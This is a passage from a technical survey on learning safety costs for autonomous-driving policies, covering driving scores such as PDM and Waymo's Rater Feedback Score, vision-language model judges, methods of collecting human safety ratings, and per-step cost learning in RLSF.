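Suppose training uses 10,000 rollouts of 1,000 steps, and the evaluator judges 1,000 of them. Applying the learned cost takes a millisecond per rollout, and training it takes ten minutes in total. These are assumptions, but not extravagant ones for a small neural network. The break-even point is then

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.001 + 600}{9{,}000} \approx 0.07 \text{ seconds per rollout}.$$

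A geometric check takes 29 microseconds a step, or about 0.03 seconds per rollout. Checking every rollout takes 300 seconds, while the learned cost takes 30 + 10 + 600 = 640 seconds. It would be quicker to skip the learning and use the geometric check throughout.

Suppose the evaluator tests each situation against all 243 combinations of what five nearby vehicles might do, simulating each combination four seconds ahead with rigid-body physics. With the ego vehicle included, that is 243 × 6 × 120 = 174,960 vehicle-steps, or about 9 seconds at SceneFactory's full speed. A rollout of 1,000 steps lasts 33 seconds, so testing once per second of driving takes about 300 seconds per rollout. Evaluating all 10,000 rollouts would take 35 days. A learned cost reduces this to three and a half days, nearly all spent on the 1,000 rollouts the evaluator judges.

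So the claim about expense is right for evaluators that explore many futures, and the same inequality applies to human evaluators, whose time costs far more than a processor's. The claim is wrong for the kind of cost function that Chirra and colleagues used. A learned cost also doesn't shorten rendering, which takes another nine days if the policy in this example drives from eight cameras and the simulator draws 100 images a second.

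The inequality assumes that the learned cost is as good as the evaluation it replaces. A faster cost function isn't useful if it misses dangerous overtakes. The number of judged rollouts *q* also depends on how training selects them, and a policy that keeps reaching new situations will keep needing labels.

### The PDM score

A program that judges driving can be very different from the script in Driver. NAVSIM, a benchmark that reuses recorded driving, rates a planned path of about four seconds using the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score. The other actors move as they did in the recording, whatever the ego vehicle does. The score takes much less computation than a full simulation, because no reactions have to be simulated and the camera images already exist.

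The score combines five terms, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PDM score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *NC*, no at-fault collision | 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision |
| *DAC*, drivable area compliance | 0 if the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area |
| *EP*, ego progress | Distance covered along the route, as a share of what a reference planner would cover |
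| *TTC*, time to collision | 0 if the ego vehicle is on course to hit something too soon |
| *C*, comfort | 0 if the acceleration or steering is too harsh |

If a path stays on the road, hits nothing and covers 80 per cent of the reference distance, but brakes harshly once, it scores (4 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.75. Because of the multiplication, no amount of progress makes up for a crash, which avoids the worst problem with the weighted sums used as driving rewards.

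Within the bracket, however, the old trade-offs still apply. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and then back onto the pavement. One path brakes hard and covers only 20 per cent of the reference distance, so it scores (1 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.50. Another carries on and passes the pedestrian with too little time to spare. It loses the points for time to collision but keeps the rest, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.58. The near miss scores higher, at least if the reference planner would also have carried on. The result therefore depends on the reference distance, which *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls "context-blind".

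A later version, the Extended PDM score (EPDMS), also multiplies by terms for traffic lights and driving in the right direction, and adds lane keeping to the average. A path fails lane keeping if it is more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds. This rule is close to the one that fails in the pothole example, and it causes the same problem. Song and colleagues scored the trained operators who drove in NAVSIM's recordings. On the test recordings, the drivers averaged 0.90 overall, with almost perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but only 0.87 each for progress and lane keeping. They lost some of those points for sensible driving, such as moving over slightly to pass a stopped vehicle.

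Xu and colleagues at Waymo object to using the PDM score in rarer situations. To detect a collision, the program needs the position and future movement of every actor, and these are hard to annotate when the actor is unusual. Their example is a flock of birds, which has no clear outline, so it isn't obvious where to draw a bounding box or what a time to collision would mean. They also object that leaving the road usually incurs a heavy penalty, even though it can be the right way to avoid an emergency. They add that comfort should matter less than safety when, say, a scooter falls in front of the car.

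Their point about leaving the road is the most serious. Because the score's terms are multiplied together, a car that swerves onto the verge to miss the fallen scooter scores 0, the same as a car that hits it, even though swerving is a far better decision. Training a planner on this score wouldn't teach it to prefer the verge, and if the planner were also rewarded for imitating ordinary driving, it might well learn to stay on the road and crash.

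The objection about comfort is weaker. Xu and colleagues write that the score "heavily prioritizes" progress and comfort, but comfort accounts for only 2 of the 12 points, so a harsh but otherwise perfect manoeuvre still scores 0.83. Hard braking usually loses more points through the progress term than through the comfort term.

How much the annotation problem matters depends on where the driving comes from. It is severe for recordings, especially the ones Waymo selected. Automatic filters picked out 0.1 per cent of 6.4 million miles of driving as unusual, and human reviewers kept about a third of that. In a simulator, the program has the position of every actor, including each bird. But somebody first has to think of adding birds, so the unusual cases may never come up. Waymo's answer to the annotation problem was to have people rate several possible paths for each scene.

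### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It is a natural candidate for the judgements that fixed rules get wrong, since it may recognise a flock of birds or a delivery van that has stopped to unload even if no one has written a rule for either.

Song and colleagues turned a vision-language model into a judge called DriveCritic. The model receives images from three forward-facing cameras, an overhead map showing two candidate paths, and the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and route instruction. It also receives each path's progress and lane-keeping scores. The prompt tells it to act as an expert driving evaluator, reason step by step and choose path A or path B. Asking for a choice avoids the need to define each point on a rating scale.

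To test it, they collected 1,166 pairs of paths in which the EPDMS rules were likely to disagree with people. Each pair contains the path that the human driver took and an alternative. In 663 pairs, one path keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the other 503, the paths differ only in progress. The paper's main author labelled all the pairs, and the judges agreed with him to very different degrees:

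| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| GPT-5, without training on the task | 55.2% |
| Ordinary image classifier, trained on the task | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

Song and colleagues deliberately picked scenes where EPDMS penalised human drivers, so its low figure applies only to those scenes and doesn't show that it is worse than a coin toss in general.

DriveCritic's 76 per cent agreement with the annotator is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always chose the human driver's path would have agreed with him 78.2 per cent of the time. He preferred that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs (608 lane-keeping pairs and 304 progress pairs). DriveCritic isn't given a label showing which path is the human's, so it can't simply follow that rule, but it could have learned to recognise human-looking paths without learning what makes them better. Nobody checked whether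 a second annotator would have given the same labels, so it's impossible to tell how close 76 per cent is to the best possible score.

The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. With the general prompt, GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 55.2 per cent of all pairs. When Song and colleagues gave it instructions distilled from the annotator's guidelines for the progress pairs, it agreed on 82 per cent of those. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of pairs, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in knowing what this annotator cares about. Song and colleagues then used GPT-5 to label the progress pairs for training, so DriveCritic partly learned one person's guidelines through GPT-5.

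The order of the paths also affects DriveCritic's choice. When Song and colleagues swapped paths A and B, it chose the same path in 81.8 per cent of pairs. An obvious precaution would be to ask twice, once in each order, and discard inconsistent answers, though this would double the cost. DriveCritic also judges from a single moment, so it can't tell whether a traffic light is about to change or a pedestrian has started walking.

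### Letting the model choose the rules

Vision-language models are poor at measuring distances from images, so *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) leaves the scoring to ordinary code. A vision-language model first selects which of seven rules apply to the scene, including those on collisions, progress and lane keeping. The code then computes a score for each selected rule and averages the scores. If a construction site blocks the lane, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule so that the car isn't penalised for driving round the site.

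DriveJudge was trained and tested on human driving that the rules had scored low. Annotators watched each stretch and said whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. In the test set of 1,083 two-second clips, 23.3 per cent were unreasonable. A common measure of such a judge is how often it gives a reasonable clip a higher score than an unreasonable one; guessing would give 50 per cent. The result was 57.7 per cent for EPDMS, 48.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 78.9 per cent for DriveJudge.

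Splitting the work seems to help. The smaller version of DriveJudge scored 78.0 per cent on this measure, against 68.7 per cent for a similar model with the same kind of training that gave its scores directly. The plain accuracy figures are less useful, because a judge that called every clip reasonable would have been right on 76.7 per cent of them. DriveJudge was right on up to 84 per cent.

Sun and colleagues also report that DriveJudge beats DriveCritic on DriveCritic's own pairs, by 82.8 to 76.3 per cent. This result is doubtful. They removed 304 pairs they considered ambiguous, leaving 862. Every pair includes the human's own path, so a measure that always picks the path closest to the human's is right exactly when the annotator preferred the human's path. This measure scored 70.53 per cent on the remaining pairs, which means the annotator preferred the human's path in 608 of them, down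 from 912 before the removal. If the labels stayed the same, the annotator had preferred the human's path in all 304 removed pairs. DriveCritic's set has exactly 304 progress pairs with that label.

If those are the pairs they removed, the comparison leaves out every case where the slower path was better but both paths had perfect scores on everything except progress. DriveJudge could not have got these right, because the faster path would score higher, or the two would tie if the model switched the progress rule off. Counting all 304 as errors would lower DriveJudge's score on the full set to 61 per cent, and counting half of them as correct would lower it to 74 per cent. Both are below DriveCritic's 76.0 per cent. This matters for safety because much of what people mean by careful driving is holding back when the rules would allow more speed.

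Sun and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 and the image classifier are also identical to those in the DriveCritic paper, even though the test set is smaller. They probably copied the figures, which therefore don't confirm the earlier results.

Another weakness is that DriveJudge, as its formula appears in the paper, averages the collision term with the other rules, whereas EPDMS multiplies by it. A path that hits something could therefore still get a decent score if it does well on comfort and progress. The model can also switch off the collision rule. That may be right when the program has mistaken a plastic bag for an obstacle, but a single misreading of the scene can also hide a crash. It would be safer to let the model switch off the rules for lane keeping, progress and comfort, but not the collision check.

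The choice between DriveJudge and EPDMS made surprisingly little difference to how planners ranked. When Sun and colleagues scored eight driving models with both methods, only two neighbours swapped places, and their DriveJudge scores were 0.001 apart. DriveJudge gave all eight models higher scores than EPDMS did, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that current planners drive better than their rule-based scores indicate. That may be true, but a judge that can ignore broken rules will tend to give higher scores to good and bad planners alike.

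### From judging to training

Neither DriveCritic nor DriveJudge was used to train a driving policy in these experiments. Both judged short planned paths, and neither study had a car follow a path and keep driving from where it ended up. Researchers already train planners on automated scores, for example in DriveDPO, but training will push a policy toward paths that its judge overrates, which is a harder test of the judge than agreeing with people on a fixed set of examples.

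The closest evidence for training comes from robot arms. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) gave a vision-language model pairs of videos, a description of the task, and images of the start and the goal. The model chose the better video in each pair or answered that the two weren't comparable. They fitted a reward to its choices, leaving out the pairs it judged not comparable, and added it to a second reward written as code. On ten simulated tasks, including hammering a nail and folding a cloth, their method learned better and faster than the alternatives they tried.

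The option to decline would be useful in driving, where two overtakes in different traffic may have nothing in common. The division between rules in code and a learned remainder would also be useful. But a robot that folds a cloth badly can try again, and its goal is visible in a picture, whereas a safe overtake can look exactly like a reckless one that happened to meet no oncoming car.

For RLSF, a vision-language model would also have to judge whether a stretch of driving was safe, rather than which of two was better. DriveJudge's question about whether driving is reasonable comes closer, but driving can be unreasonable without being unsafe, such as when a car dawdles on an empty road. Computing time is less of an obstacle. If a model takes five seconds per rollout, judging all 10,000 rollouts from the earlier example takes 14 hours, while judging 1,000 and learning to predict the rest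 takes about an hour and a half.

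## Collecting judgements of trajectories from people

People can judge driving in several ways, which take different amounts of time and support different conclusions about the boundary between safe and unsafe driving. Someone watching a car overtake a lorry can label the manoeuvre safe or unsafe, score it out of ten, or say whether another overtake was better. Someone in the driver's seat can take the wheel or demonstrate the whole manoeuvre.

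### Labels, scores and takeovers

| What the person does | What follows from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels one moment | Whether that moment was safe | How dangerous an unsafe moment was |
| Labels a segment or a trajectory | If "safe", every moment in it was safe | If "unsafe", which moments were to blame |
| Gives a score | Roughly how good the driving was | Whether it lost points for danger or for something else |
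| Prefers A to B | A was better than B | Whether either was safe |
| Takes the wheel | The person expected trouble | When the mistake began |
| Demonstrates | This way of driving is acceptable | Which other ways are acceptable |

Suppose a trajectory counts as safe if all its steps are safe, and unsafe otherwise. The forty-second drive behind the lorry has one step per second, so the label "safe" means that all forty steps were safe. "Unsafe" means only that at least one step was unsafe, which leaves 2⁴⁰ − 1 possible patterns of safe and unsafe steps, or about a trillion. For a five-second segment, there are only 31. Shorter segments make a fault easier to locate, but they also remove context. If a segment begins with the ego vehicle already in the oncoming lane, the evaluator can't see how much clear road it had when it pulled out.

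Labelling every moment avoids the guesswork but takes longer. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) timed a person giving feedback on a simple car-racing game. Labelling a single frame took 1.7 seconds on average, so labelling a 50-frame segment took about 80 seconds. Comparing two 20-frame clips took about 7 seconds. Beyond the first 20 minutes of labelling, the car also scored more points with a reward learned from comparisons than with one learned from the same amount of time spent labelling frames.

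A score also shows how much better one trajectory was than another, if everyone uses the scale in the same way. One person may give a trajectory a 6 and another may give it an 8 for the same quality of driving, unless the instructions define what each point means.

A takeover is strong evidence that something was wrong, because the person felt the car move and had to act in time. But the takeover comes later than the mistake. At 25 metres per second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 37.5 metres between noticing the danger and taking over, and the policy may have made its mistake before the driver noticed anything. The absence of a takeover is weaker evidence that the driving was safe, since a driver may let a risky lane change finish because interfering halfway would be worse.

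### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn comparisons into numbers. It gives each step a reward, adds these up to a total *R* for each trajectory, and predicts the probability that a person prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Training adjusts the step rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If the patient overtake has a total reward of 3 and the cut-in has a total of 1, the model predicts that people prefer the patient overtake with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88.

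Only the difference between the totals matters. Totals of −7 and −9 also give 0.88, so the model can't distinguish a pair of good overtakes from a pair of terrible ones. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts back in 6 metres ahead of the lorry in clip A and 3 metres ahead in clip B, both at 25 metres per second. Nearly everyone will prefer A, although both are unsafe. More comparisons of this kind improve the ranking but don't show where in it safe driving begins. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) add in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons don't determine the reward of each step either, because many sets of step rewards produce the same order.

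Asking people only which clip is better is a serious problem for constrained reinforcement learning, which requires knowing whether a policy stays within a limit. The simplest remedy is to ask whether each clip is safe as well. Researchers could also include a clip that people have already agreed is only just acceptable, and count any clip judged better than it as safe. They would need a different clip for each kind of situation, though, because a following distance that is just acceptable on a dry highway is too short in rain.

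### What demonstrations leave open

Recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful and need no labels, but careful drivers stay well away from the limit. If every driver in a set of recordings keeps at least 40 metres from the car in front, the limit may be 39 metres or 20. There may also be no limit, if nobody had a reason to drive closer.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, worked out exactly how much safe demonstrations can prove. They describe each way of driving by the average values of some features, such as speed and closeness to other cars, and assume that every cost is a weighted sum of those features. If two policies both respect the limit, then so does a mixture that uses the first policy for a share *p* of trips, because its cost is an average of theirs:

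$$J^c(\text{mixture}) = p\,J^c(\pi_1) + (1-p)\,J^c(\pi_2) \le c_{max}$$

Their method, CoCoRL, accepts only policies whose features match such a mixture. They prove that no method can safely accept more policies without further assumptions.

CoCoRL can reject a policy that is more careful than the ones it accepts. Suppose one demonstrator spends 2 per cent of the time close to other cars and 10 per cent above the speed limit, while another spends 6 per cent and 2 per cent. An even mixture of the two spends 4 per cent and 6 per cent, so CoCoRL accepts a policy with those figures. It rejects a policy that spends only 2 per cent of the time on each, although people would call that policy more careful. The demonstrations don't show that closeness and speeding are bad, which a person could say in one sentence.

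In a simulated four-way intersection, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, even when the car had to go straight and the demonstrations contained only left and right turns. It needed about 200 computer-generated demonstrations to drive well. When the search found no policy in the accepted set, the car stood still before the intersection by default. Lindner and colleagues also tried inferring a reward to explain the demonstrations. The resulting policies usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and following distances when these conflicted with the reward.

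A bolder assumption is that whatever drivers rarely do is forbidden. *How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) applied this assumption to recorded traffic on an American highway. A planner chose the best of 91 candidate paths, which combined seven sideways positions with 13 speeds. A neural network then estimated how closely each step resembled the recorded driving. Steps that looked unusual served as examples of forbidden driving, and the recorded drivers' own steps as examples of permitted driving. A second network learned to separate the two, and the planner planned again under the new restrictions.

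The final planner hit another vehicle in 0.5 per cent of tests and left the road in 0.3 per cent. In 1.6 per cent it found no permitted path. These figures come from single short plans in which the other cars moved as recorded, so they don't show how the planner would drive over a whole trip.

Treating rare behaviour as unsafe also forbids some safe driving and permits some unsafe driving. It would tend to forbid swerving onto the verge to miss a fallen scooter, because that is rare, and to permit following too closely on a busy highway, because that is common. Learning the limit between safe and unsafe driving requires examples of both, so somebody has to judge some driving unsafe.

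### How Waymo collects ratings

For the WOD-E2E dataset, Xu and colleagues asked people to score good and bad paths through the same scene. The dataset has 4,021 segments of unusual driving, each 20 seconds long, which total 22 hours, although the paper states "approximately 12 hours". Waymo has published ratings only for the 479 validation segments and keeps those for the 1,505 test segments hidden. With three rated paths per segment, outside researchers have 1,437 scores to learn from.

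The procedure has four steps:

1. **Choose the critical moment.** Labellers watch the whole video and work out what the car should do. They then pick the earliest frame in which the event is visible and note their reasons.
2. **Generate paths.** A motion-prediction model produces up to 64 different five-second paths from that moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then takes a varied sample, often the leftmost, middle and rightmost path of a group. Usually fewer than 12 remain.
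3. **Choose three.** At least one must be a good response. The other two should be different manoeuvres and may be poor ones.
4. **Score them.** Each path starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault.

| Fault | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Safety, such as a collision or near miss | 2 |
| Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reacting too late | 2 |
| Needless, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
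| Inefficiency, such as hesitating or changing lanes without need | 1 |

The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a path has several faults at once.

The first step asks labellers to choose the earliest frame in which the event is visible, but also one in which the car has already begun to respond. If a pedestrian appears and the car starts braking a second later, no frame satisfies both instructions. Choosing the later frame skips the second in which a slow reaction would show, even though reaction time is one of the five things raters score.

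A bigger problem for learning safety is the size of the deductions. A path with one safety fault and no other fault scores 8, while Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a "safe and feasible" path. A near miss can therefore pass easily. A collision can too under the rule as written, although most collisions probably also involve a late reaction, for which raters can deduct extra points. A path that brakes needlessly and then hesitates also scores 8. The total is reasonable for ranking paths, but a model trained to treat every score of 6 or more as "safe" would learn to classify near misses as safe. It would be better to store the five deductions separately and use the safety deduction as the label.

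Raters can move back and forth through the recording and see how each path would meet the other actors, but those actors move as they did in the recording, whatever the new path does. Suppose the recorded car stayed in its lane and the driver behind in the next lane kept going at 30 metres per second. A path that changes lanes may appear to end in a collision, although the driver behind would have slowed down. A path can also look safer than it is. If the other driver braked in the recording to let the car in, the gap stays open even for a hesitant path that would have lost it.

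Raters who see the recorded future may also judge with hindsight. A rater who knows that the oncoming lane stayed empty may approve an overtake before a blind bend, even though the driver did not know this when pulling out.

### The Rater Feedback Score

A new planner will almost never produce exactly one of the three rated paths. The Rater Feedback Score therefore gives its path the score of a rated path nearby, and reduces the score if the match is poor. It compares positions at 3 and 5 seconds, with these limits on the error:

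| Time | Sideways | Lengthwise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

The full limits apply if the rated path starts at 11 metres per second or more. They shrink steadily at lower speeds and reach half their size at 1.4 metres per second. For a rated path with score *s*, the result at each time is

$$s \times 0.1^{\max\{\max(\Delta_{lng}/\tau_{lng},\; \Delta_{lat}/\tau_{lat}) - 1,\; 0\}}$$

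where Δ is the error and τ the limit, lengthwise or sideways. At each time, the highest result among the three rated paths counts. The final score is the average over the two times, or 4 if the average is lower.

In a hypothetical example, a rated path has a score of 8 and starts at 15 metres per second. A planner's path is 6 metres ahead of it after 3 seconds but within the limits after 5, and the other two rated paths are too far away to matter. The error at 3 seconds is 6/4 = 1.5 times the 4-metre limit, so the score there is 8 × 0.1^0.5 = 2.53. The score at 5 seconds is 8, so the average is (2.53 + 8)/2 = 5.3.

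Scoring a planner by raters' judgements has an advantage over measuring its distance from the recorded drive, which penalises the planner for passing an obstacle on the left when the recorded car passed it on the right. With raters' judgements, either route can score well if raters approved of both. Among 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard, the two measures were only loosely related.

However, a planner's path can stay within these limits and still lead to a crash. Suppose a path with a score of 10 passes a cyclist after 5 seconds with 1.5 metres to spare. A planner's path that runs 1.7 metres closer at that point hits the cyclist, but it is within the 1.8-metre limit. If it also matches at 3 seconds, it scores 10.

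Because the score has a floor of 4, it doesn't show how bad the worst paths are. A path that matches a rated path with a score of 1 gets 4, as does one that turns right when all three rated paths turn left. A good path that nobody rated may also get 4. A planner can average 8 by scoring 8 every time, or by scoring 10 in two-thirds of scenes and 4 in the rest. The highest average that Xu and colleagues discuss is 7.99, and an average alone doesn't show which kind of planner produced it. Some teams already train planners on this score, so the problem affects training as well as the ranking.

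To check the formula, Xu and colleagues improved a planner in three ways that should help in unusual scenes, such as giving it more cameras. Its score rose each time, from 7.14 to 7.39 overall. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the formula. A stronger test would be to have people rate the planners' own paths and compare those ratings with the formula's scores.

### How far raters agree

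Xu and colleagues do not report a figure for agreement between raters, and a single person labelled the DriveCritic pairs. Kazantzidis and colleagues asked a second person to answer the same 600 queries about their racing game. In each query, the person said whether each of two clips was safe and, if both were, which was better. Driving on the grass or the kerb counted as unsafe.

| | At least one clip unsafe | Both clips safe |
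|---|---|---|
| Both people answered and agreed | 287 | 75 |
| Both people answered and disagreed | 6 | 22 |
| Only one person answered | 32 | 6 |

Both people skipped the other 172 queries, because the computer-generated images were faulty or the case was unclear. Of the queries both answered, they disagreed on 2 per cent of those involving an unsafe clip and 23 per cent of the rest. People apparently agree much more about danger than about style, which supports asking about danger separately.

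The 2 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for real roads. It leaves out the queries that one person skipped. With those included, the two people did not give matching answers on 12 per cent of the queries with an unsafe clip. Real roads also involve overtaking, where no visible line like the edge of the grass separates safe from unsafe. Even in the game, many disagreements were about cars that drove close to the edge or had only partly returned to the road. The second person was more lenient in these cases, and the car trained on that person's answers drove nearer the edge, though it stayed off the grass.

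Raw agreement can also look high because most driving is safe. If two raters each call 90 per cent of clips safe but pick them at random, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this chance agreement. If the raters agree on 90 per cent of clips, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

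Judging a trajectory from video is different from judging it in the car. When a car brakes at 5 m/s², a passenger is pushed against the seat belt with a force of about half their weight, but a viewer only sees the scene slow down. A wide-angle camera also makes other vehicles look further away. But a viewer can replay the clip and see a car that was in the passenger's blind spot. Neither Waymo nor Kazantzidis and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgement, so the size of the difference is unknown for both datasets. Showing speeds, gaps and braking on the screen should reduce it. A safety driver could also rate some trips straight afterwards, to check whether the video raters agree.

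### Recording reasons

A person may reject an overtake because of danger, discomfort or delay. Kazantzidis and colleagues use their two safety questions to separate danger from the other reasons. If only clip A is safe, the learner's target for the probability of preferring A is 1. If both clips are safe and the person prefers A, the target is 0.75. If both are unsafe, or both are safe and equally good, the target is 0.5.

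Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the two trajectories' total rewards. No finite difference gives a probability of 1, so training toward that value keeps pushing the totals apart. A safety fault therefore affects the learned reward more than a matter of taste does.

The extra questions took little time, raising the average query from 7.4 seconds for a plain comparison that allowed ties to 7.9 seconds. Over ten test runs, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain comparisons, but it earned fewer points because it slowed down for bends. Plain comparisons had shown no clear safety benefit over frame labels, so the improvement came from the safety answers rather than the comparison format.

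The targets lose some of this information, because two clips that the person called unsafe get the same 0.5 as two equally good ones. For fitting a cost function, it makes more sense to keep the two safety answers as labels and use the preference only for the reward.

In a harder version with potholes and other cars, people also chose the most serious reason, and each reason had its own weight. When potholes had a slightly lower weight than grass, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Reversing the weights reversed the result. Lowering the weight for hitting cars also affected potholes, because collisions pushed the car into them. So even if a designer collects feedback to avoid weights, someone still has to tune the weights on the reasons.

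Nayak and colleagues instead attach reasons to the clip that the person prefers, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". They collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot and trained a network to predict both the choice and the reasons. Adding the learned reward to a hand-written one raised the robot's success rate from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the rest of the human feedback.

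Their reasons have the same weakness as the comparisons. "Safe clearance" explains why someone preferred one path, but the other path may have been safe too. For lane changes and overtakes, recording what was wrong with each clip is more useful.

### Raters with different tastes

One rater may like brisk driving and another a gentle ride, while both object to tailgating. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract the preferences that such raters share. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of −*K* for every unsafe step. If the penalty is large enough, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. For clips of 20 steps in which the personal part adds or subtracts at most one point per step, *K* has to exceed 2 × 20 × 1 = 40.

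Under these conditions, a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it also reflects the tastes of whoever answered most often. Lin and Brown prove that a group that supplies a large enough share of the comparisons determines the entire ranking. With ten trajectories, a share above 90 per cent is always enough, and a smaller share is enough if the disputed trajectories are far apart in that group's ranking. In one experiment, the majority preferred a slow robot and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward penalised danger but also favoured slowness.

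Their alternative is to learn several policies instead of one reward. A network infers a person's preferences from a batch of their choices, and a policy learns to drive the robot as someone with those preferences would like. For a new task, another policy switches between these ways of driving to earn as much task reward as possible. Since every way of driving avoids what everyone rejects, the combination should also be safe.

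Lin and Brown tested this on six simulated control tasks with computer-generated preferences. In the table, a task reward of 1 matches a method with access to the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 matches a method that ignores safety.

| What training used | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one reward from mixed preferences | 0.82 | 0.05 |
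| Switching between learned policies (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Task reward plus one reward from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The last row is the most useful for anyone who can still choose what to ask people. Asking about safety alone gave better average results than collecting mixed preferences and separating out safety afterwards. The more complicated method is for existing data that mixes safety with other preferences.

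Neither approach helps much when people disagree about safety itself. If one rater accepts a headway of 1 second and another insists on 1.8, they disagree about the gaps in between. Counting a clip as unsafe when any rater objects is cautious but sensitive to mistakes. If five raters each wrongly reject 5 per cent of safe clips, and their mistakes are independent, this rule would mislabel 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent of safe clips. A majority vote would reduce this to about 0.1 per cent, but it would also discard the objection of a single rater who noticed a cyclist behind a van. If researchers keep every answer and the reason for it, they can look at such cases before choosing a rule.

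### A rating instruction for lane changes and overtakes

With the instruction below, raters judge danger separately from their own preferences about driving style, and they do so before they know the outcome. An overtake that needs 500 metres of clear road but starts with 400 should fail at the first question, even if the oncoming driver brakes and there is no crash. At least two people should rate each clip without seeing each other's answers. The screen should show the ego vehicle's speed and its distance from nearby vehicles. Nobody has tested this exact wording, so researchers should try it on a small set of clips first and rewrite any question that raters interpret in different ways.

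1. Watch until the video pauses, just before the car moves over. From what you can see, is it safe to go now? Answer *yes*, *no* or *can't tell*.
2. Watch the rest. Mark the first moment at which the car's driving was unsafe, or choose *none*. Don't change your first answer.
3. If you marked a moment, choose the main reason: *not enough clear road*, *view blocked*, *too close to another road user*, *forced someone to brake hard or swerve*, *too fast*, or *other*.
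4. If another driver caused the danger, say so, and judge only how the car responded.
5. Don't call driving unsafe because it was slow, hesitant or uncomfortable. Don't call it safe because nobody crashed.
6. If you have rated two clips of the same situation and both were safe, say which ride you would prefer, or choose *no difference*.

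## Learning a cost function from labelled trajectories

A rater who watches forty seconds of driving and answers "unsafe" gives one label to forty steps, but PPO-Lagrangian needs a cost for every step, including the steps of trajectories that nobody rated. Working out which steps of a trajectory caused its label is called credit assignment.

Comparing trajectories makes it possible to identify the unsafe step. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a lorry, cuts in ahead of it and then brakes in one segment, but only follows and brakes in another. The evaluator labels the first segment unsafe and the second safe. If the danger lies in single steps, cutting in must be the cause. *SafeMIL* (2025) describes the general problem, multiple instance learning, in which a bag of examples counts as positive if at least one of them is positive. In the standard definition, the examples in a bag are unordered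 and independent, whereas each moment of driving depends on the one before.

RLSF mostly treats a segment as a bag of steps. TraCeS uses a network that processes the steps in order.

### Why the obvious loss fails

In RLSF, the evaluator watches a whole trajectory and then labels contiguous segments of *k* steps as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues preferred this rule to counting the unsafe steps or leaving the decision to the evaluator, because they expected people to apply it more consistently.

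A neural network estimates $p_t$, the probability that step *t* is safe, from the state and action at that step. Since a segment is safe only if every step is safe, its estimated probability of being safe is the product

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_t.$$

The usual way to train the network is to minimise the likelihood loss, which is small when the estimates make the evaluator's labels probable:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\sum_t \log p_t & \text{if the label is safe} \\ -\log\big(1-\prod_t p_t\big) & \text{if the label is unsafe.} \end{cases}$$

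The product becomes very small over a long segment. If the network gives each of 500 steps a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the whole segment's probability of being safe is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. If an untrained network gives each step a 50 per cent chance, the product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss for an unsafe label is then −log(1 − 0) = 0, so the network learns nothing from it. A safe label on the same segment has a loss of 500 × ln 2, or about 347.

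Chirra and colleagues trained a network with this loss for a few steps and measured the gradients, which determine how far each step moves the network's parameters. The gradients were large at first, then quickly vanished or exploded.

### Giving each step its segment's label

RLSF therefore uses a surrogate loss. For an unsafe segment, it replaces the probability that at least one step is unsafe with the probability that every step is unsafe:

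$$1-\prod_t p_t \quad\longrightarrow\quad \prod_t (1-p_t).$$

The loss for an unsafe label becomes $-\sum_t \log(1-p_t)$. The loss for either label is now a sum with one term per step, so it no longer contains a long product that can shrink toward zero. In practice, RLSF copies the segment's label onto each step and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps.

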